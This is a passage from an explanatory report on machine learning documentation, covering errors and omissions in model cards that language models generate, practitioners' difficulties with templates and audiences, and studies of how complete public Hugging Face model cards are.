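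Two language models then checked each section against its sources, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 each had one to three incorrect sections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and the source it cited, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were claims that the sources did not support.

These figures call for some caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and helped check them, and the researchers did not confirm by hand that the sections marked as wrong were wrong. A card could also count as fully correct with sections left empty, and 41 of the 48 cards had no results for combinations of groups, such as older women.

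Some errors occurred because sources disagreed. For Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognition model, the generated card followed the research paper in saying that the model divides sound into 80 frequency bands, but the model's configuration file gives 128. Automation can therefore copy an outdated fact into a new document, where it looks current.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of what generated cards leave out. They collected 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a GitHub project and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Language models wrote reference cards from all three sources, and people checked samples. Ten language models then wrote cards from the papers alone.

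They measure completeness as the share of the reference card's filled fields that the generated card also fills. If the generated card fills 15 of 20 such fields, its completeness is 0.75, whether or not the entries are right. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 0.79 on model cards and 0.70 on dataset cards. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers had also used it to select source passages for the reference cards.

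On average, the ten models scored above 0.7 on explicit topics such as model details and performance, but below 0.5 on ethical considerations and maintenance. When the researchers gave the best model all three sources, its cards barely improved. They conclude that the model had trouble finding and using scattered information, and advise treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

Both studies tested models from 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, and they probably make fewer mistakes when they copy a number or search a long document, but they still need a source for the information. Toma and colleagues regenerated the cards of the 26 models that had a research paper, this time without the paper. All 26 new cards still gave the type of model, which the remaining files made clear, but none gave a reason for the choice of training data. Some simple facts disappeared too,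 including the model's date in 23 cards.

Most models that companies build for their own use have no research paper. The 48 models in this study were also among the most popular on Hugging Face, and the researchers kept only those whose existing model cards were long. A typical company's files are likely to contain less information for a language model to use.

Missing reasons are a particular risk because a language model may invent them. In a separate test, Toma and colleagues asked an older Gemini model to rearrange the 48 original cards into a standard template without adding anything. Eight of the rearranged cards contained invented or misread material in the section on why the developers chose their training data. The researchers think Gemini inferred some of these reasons from features such as the size of the model being documented.

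A language model could read the bank's 85% threshold from its code and correct the card whenever the threshold changed. It could also find the reason for choosing 85% if someone had recorded it in a ticket or in rough notes from the meeting. Without such a record, the card should leave the reason blank, because a reviewer can check the number against the code, but only someone who was at the meeting could recognize a plausible explanation as false.

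## What to write, and for whom

A team that has the time and tools for documentation still has to decide what goes into it. Chang and Custis describe three difficulties with content. Published templates include questions that teams can't answer, teams don't know how much detail to give, and engineers struggle to explain their work to people outside their field.

### Templates and the question of misuse

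Nine of the 24 participants used public templates such as model cards and FactSheets as a useful starting point, adapting the questions to their own organizations. Several practitioners also took ideas for structure from the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, a European Commission self-assessment guide built around seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. Teams with nothing to start from had a harder time. A consultant on a new team said they had not decided whether to write more about their algorithms or their methods.

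One participant complained that a template had too many questions, some of them hard to answer, and cut it down. Several participants had particular trouble with questions about how other people might use or misuse their dataset or model, and what effects that might have. One said, "we don't know what we don't know."

If the bank in the earlier loan example left the field on out-of-scope uses blank, a reader could not tell whether it had looked for misuses and found none or had never looked. A team could reduce this confusion by listing the uses it considered, even if the list is incomplete. Shortening the template carries a similar risk, because a team that drops the hardest questions will probably drop the ones about misuse.

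### How much detail, and in what language

Building a model involves a lot of trial and error, and a record of every decision would overwhelm writer and reader. One participant worried that too much detail "turns into a wall of documentation" that nobody reads, while too little could mean the team had not really explored the model's limitations.

Some participants said they couldn't find the right level of detail because they didn't know who their readers were or what those readers needed. At the bank, no single level suits both data scientists and loan officers. A data scientist who inherits the loan model needs to know which experiments failed and why the threshold is 85%, while a loan officer needs to know when to question a refusal.

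Engineers also found it hard to simplify complex algorithms for readers without a basic understanding of machine learning. Writing for these readers can require statistics, qualitative insight and data visualization, and many engineers have no training in some of these. One machine learning engineer had written only technical documentation, such as docstrings (short notes in code that describe what a function does for other programmers).

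Some engineers struggled to switch between code and prose. One said, "If I'm in a coding mode, I lose my language ability." Protected time for writing would help them, but they would still need to learn how to write for a loan officer.

### Sharing the writing

Engineers usually write even the non-technical documents because they know the data and models best. Chang and Custis suggest that colleagues take over parts of the work:

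- Product or project managers can set the overall structure and add qualitative insights.
- Business analysts or sales specialists can write the overview, make charts and check that non-specialists can follow the text.
- User experience or content designers can reword the template's questions so that writers understand them, and make the finished document easier to use.
- Technical writers can polish the text and adapt technical information for different readers.

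Some teams in the study already had several people contribute, but this detailed division of roles is the researchers' proposal. It would suit large companies better than startups, which may employ none of these specialists. It also creates new risks, since a sales specialist has a reason to make the model look good. An engineer should therefore check the overview before it goes out.

*A Second Set of Eyes* (2026) studies ordinary software documentation, drawing on interviews with 31 technical writers. The researchers chose them because, beyond polishing text, they coordinate the review of documents among colleagues. Someone would have to coordinate reviews of model cards too, especially if four or five people wrote them.

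One consultant described a team in which business analysts wrote the requirements, developers built the software and testers checked it. Each person depended on the previous person's work, so the analysts had to write clearly or "the next person will not get it." Writers on such a team are bound to find out quickly if a document is unclear, whereas people who write model cards for outsiders rarely do, since their readers may never contact them.

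### Asking the readers

A few participants got around this by asking readers for frequent feedback, from which they learned whether a document was too long or had left out something important. Practitioners who worked for clients relied on this most. One said their team often revised a document several times in response to clients' comments.

These practitioners often had to make sure that clients read the documents, which clients needed to deploy the models and reproduce the results. Their firms therefore made readability a priority. A client who calls tech support without ever opening the document can't give feedback on it, but the firm could still learn from the calls. If several clients ask the same question, the document probably doesn't answer it or the answer is hard to find.

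Client feedback also favors the client's concerns. The practitioner whose team kept revising its documents said the aim was partly "making a client happy." A bank that buys a loan model will ask how to install it and how accurate it is. Applicants who are refused loans have no part in that conversation, so even after several rounds of revision, the bank could like a document that contains nothing about unfair refusals.

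### Biologit's unanswered questions

Before launching its first product, Biologit, the drug safety startup in the first ABOUT ML pilot, had built an extensive set of documents from scratch, using resources from Partnership on AI (PAI) and other references. According to PAI, the team followed the guidelines "meticulously" but still had many questions about what it was documenting, why, and for whom.

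In the workshops, the team examined its documentation process and its readers' needs, then wrote a specification of what it wanted to document, how, and for which readers. Tanjaya reports that the team also concluded that its documents for users needed friendlier language and more tailoring to different audiences. Tanjaya adds that the team recognized that members had to coordinate better on the documents they were creating, which led to a more structured review of their practices.

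Biologit's chief technology officer, Bruno Ohana, said at a PAI meeting in 2022 that the company's documents were gradually becoming "more targeted and more relevant." He also said that giving users a manual was not enough and that the company had to involve them in learning to use AI safely.

The evidence for these improvements is what the participants themselves reported. Ohana was speaking at a PAI event, and Biologit's customers may see its documents differently. The pilots also included no close study of regulators as readers, although the Biologit team wanted to know how to present its documents in a heavily regulated field.

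Tanjaya recommends that other organizations map their readers' experience in the same way, even if the readers can't take part. Working without readers makes the exercise easy to arrange, but the team can then only record what it already believes about them. Showing a draft to two or three readers would be a better check.

### A document for each reader, or one format for all?

Tailoring documents makes them easier to read but harder to compare. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) analyzed 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38, and even licenses under eight. A person or program comparing ten models would first have to work out which section of each card has the relevant facts.

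Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every high-impact model should report, in a form that both people and software can read. Tanjaya also favors standardization, partly because governments' overlapping requirements create unnecessary work, but argues that one document can't serve every audience. Intuit's pilot team thought it would help if the documents for all models contained the same information, but also wanted short extracts for colleagues who work with the responsible AI and legal staff. The team thought customers might want to know where Intuit's products use AI and what happens to their data.

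A team can do both by keeping one standard record and presenting it differently to each group. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies this idea to test results. Its summary mode, meant mainly for regulators and other non-technical readers, explains in plain language where results came from, whether others could reproduce them and whether they are comparable. The cards also include a warning when two scores come from different test setups. Interviewees were generally positive about the cards, and one called the time saved "huge."

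The bank could do the same with its refusal rates. In its standard record, it would state that the model would have refused 11% of past borrowers under 30 who repaid. In a leaflet for applicants, it could explain that the model would have turned away about one in nine young borrowers who repaid their loans. A regulator could still compare the 11% with another bank's figure, provided both banks calculated it the same way.

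Early tests suggest that people like shorter and better organized documents:

- *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59, and compliance experts gave them 69 and 58. Among ordinary individuals, 70% strongly preferred the card.
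- *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) compared the original documentation of three language models with a version divided into standard modules. In a small pilot, practitioners favored the modular version in 93.5% of judgments about quick understanding and 96.8% of judgments about which they would consult. The researchers caution that this is not definitive evidence of better work.

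Readers may prefer a short document even when it leaves out something they need. *EvalCards* suggests a more demanding test, which would compare whether readers of concise and detailed versions can find out how an evaluation was run, recognize unsupported claims and see how to challenge them. The results would be a better guide to the right level of detail than readers' preferences.

### What public model cards contain

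Many public model cards are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. About 67% had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. When developers adapted an existing model, the new card was on average about half as long as the original model's. About 30% of adapted models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated." A short card can be reasonable if it links to the original, but adapting a model changes its behavior, so the original test results may no longer apply.

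The largest recent measurement of what model cards cover is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026). From about 2.9 million models, the researchers kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool to collect information about each model into a machine-readable inventory, then checked which fields the tool had filled. On average, the inventories covered 19.5% of the model card fields (median 16.7%).

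These figures probably understate what the cards contain, and the 19.5% is a better measure of what the tool could retrieve than of what developers wrote. Seven fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics, were empty in all 97,940 inventories, yet Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in over 90% of their 100 cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results.

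Comparisons between models in the same data are more reliable, because the tool treated them all alike. The tool found technical limitations for 49% of the models with a named dataset and a linked research paper, but for only 7% of those with neither.

Two smaller studies looked at the cards more directly. Mamirov and colleagues graded each topic in their 100 cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people check 39 items in the cards of 500 popular sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the share of models with at least some information on each topic. A dash means the study gave no comparable figure.

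| Topic | Erfan and colleagues: 97,940 models | Mamirov and colleagues: 100 cards | Kadasi and colleagues: 500 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 39% | – | about 32% |
| Limitations or bias | 17% (limitations) | about 60% (bias and fairness) | 4% (bias, risks and limitations) |
| Safety evaluation | 10% | about 65% | – |
| Uses the model is not suited to | – | about 60% | 1% |

The figures differ so much partly because of how the researchers chose the models. Kadasi and colleagues started with 1,207 sentiment models, and the top 100 accounted for over 99.99% of all downloads. Most of their 500 models therefore had hardly any users, and less popular models also tended to have emptier cards. The 1% figure may be far too low for the models people rely on. Mamirov and colleagues' figures include cards that only touched on a topic, and many of the passages on safety and bias were superficial.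 Over 80% of the cards in that study had no information on interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's decisions.

Scores for whole companies also depend on what the researchers look for. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score public documentation for 50 models, giving safety tests and severe risks 45% of the total weight. xAI's models scored about 80%, but the company scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers data, computing power and effects on society much more fully.

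In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with what ethics guidelines recommend. They drew 43 requirements from sources that included 26 guidelines and three documentation frameworks, then looked for them in ten cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Together, the praised cards covered 13 of the requirements, and the trending cards together covered 11.

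The ten cards contained almost nothing on fairness, and none covered explainability, how users keep control over decisions, or trade-offs between competing goals such as accuracy and fairness. Ten cards are too few to show how common each gap is, but even the praised cards left out most of what the guidelines ask for.

Part of the gap comes from the templates. The original model card format covers 20 of the 43 requirements, IBM's FactSheet covers 24, and the European Commission's assessment list covers 34. A developer who completed every section of a model card could still omit more than half of the requirements. But adding the missing questions would make the template much longer, and one of Chang and Custis's interviewees had already shortened a template because it had too many questions.

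Limitations and unsuitable uses are among the topics most often missing from public cards, and interviewees found questions about misuse especially hard. That difficulty may explain some of these gaps, but the card studies did not measure causes. A developer may leave a section empty after failing to answer it, or may never have tried. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest lack of awareness, difficulty understanding the questions, disinterest and perceived irrelevance as possible reasons, and call for research into how developers see the guidelines.

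The people who write these cards also differ from the practitioners Chang and Custis interviewed. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, including a student who adapts one over a weekend and has no clients or legal department asking for records.
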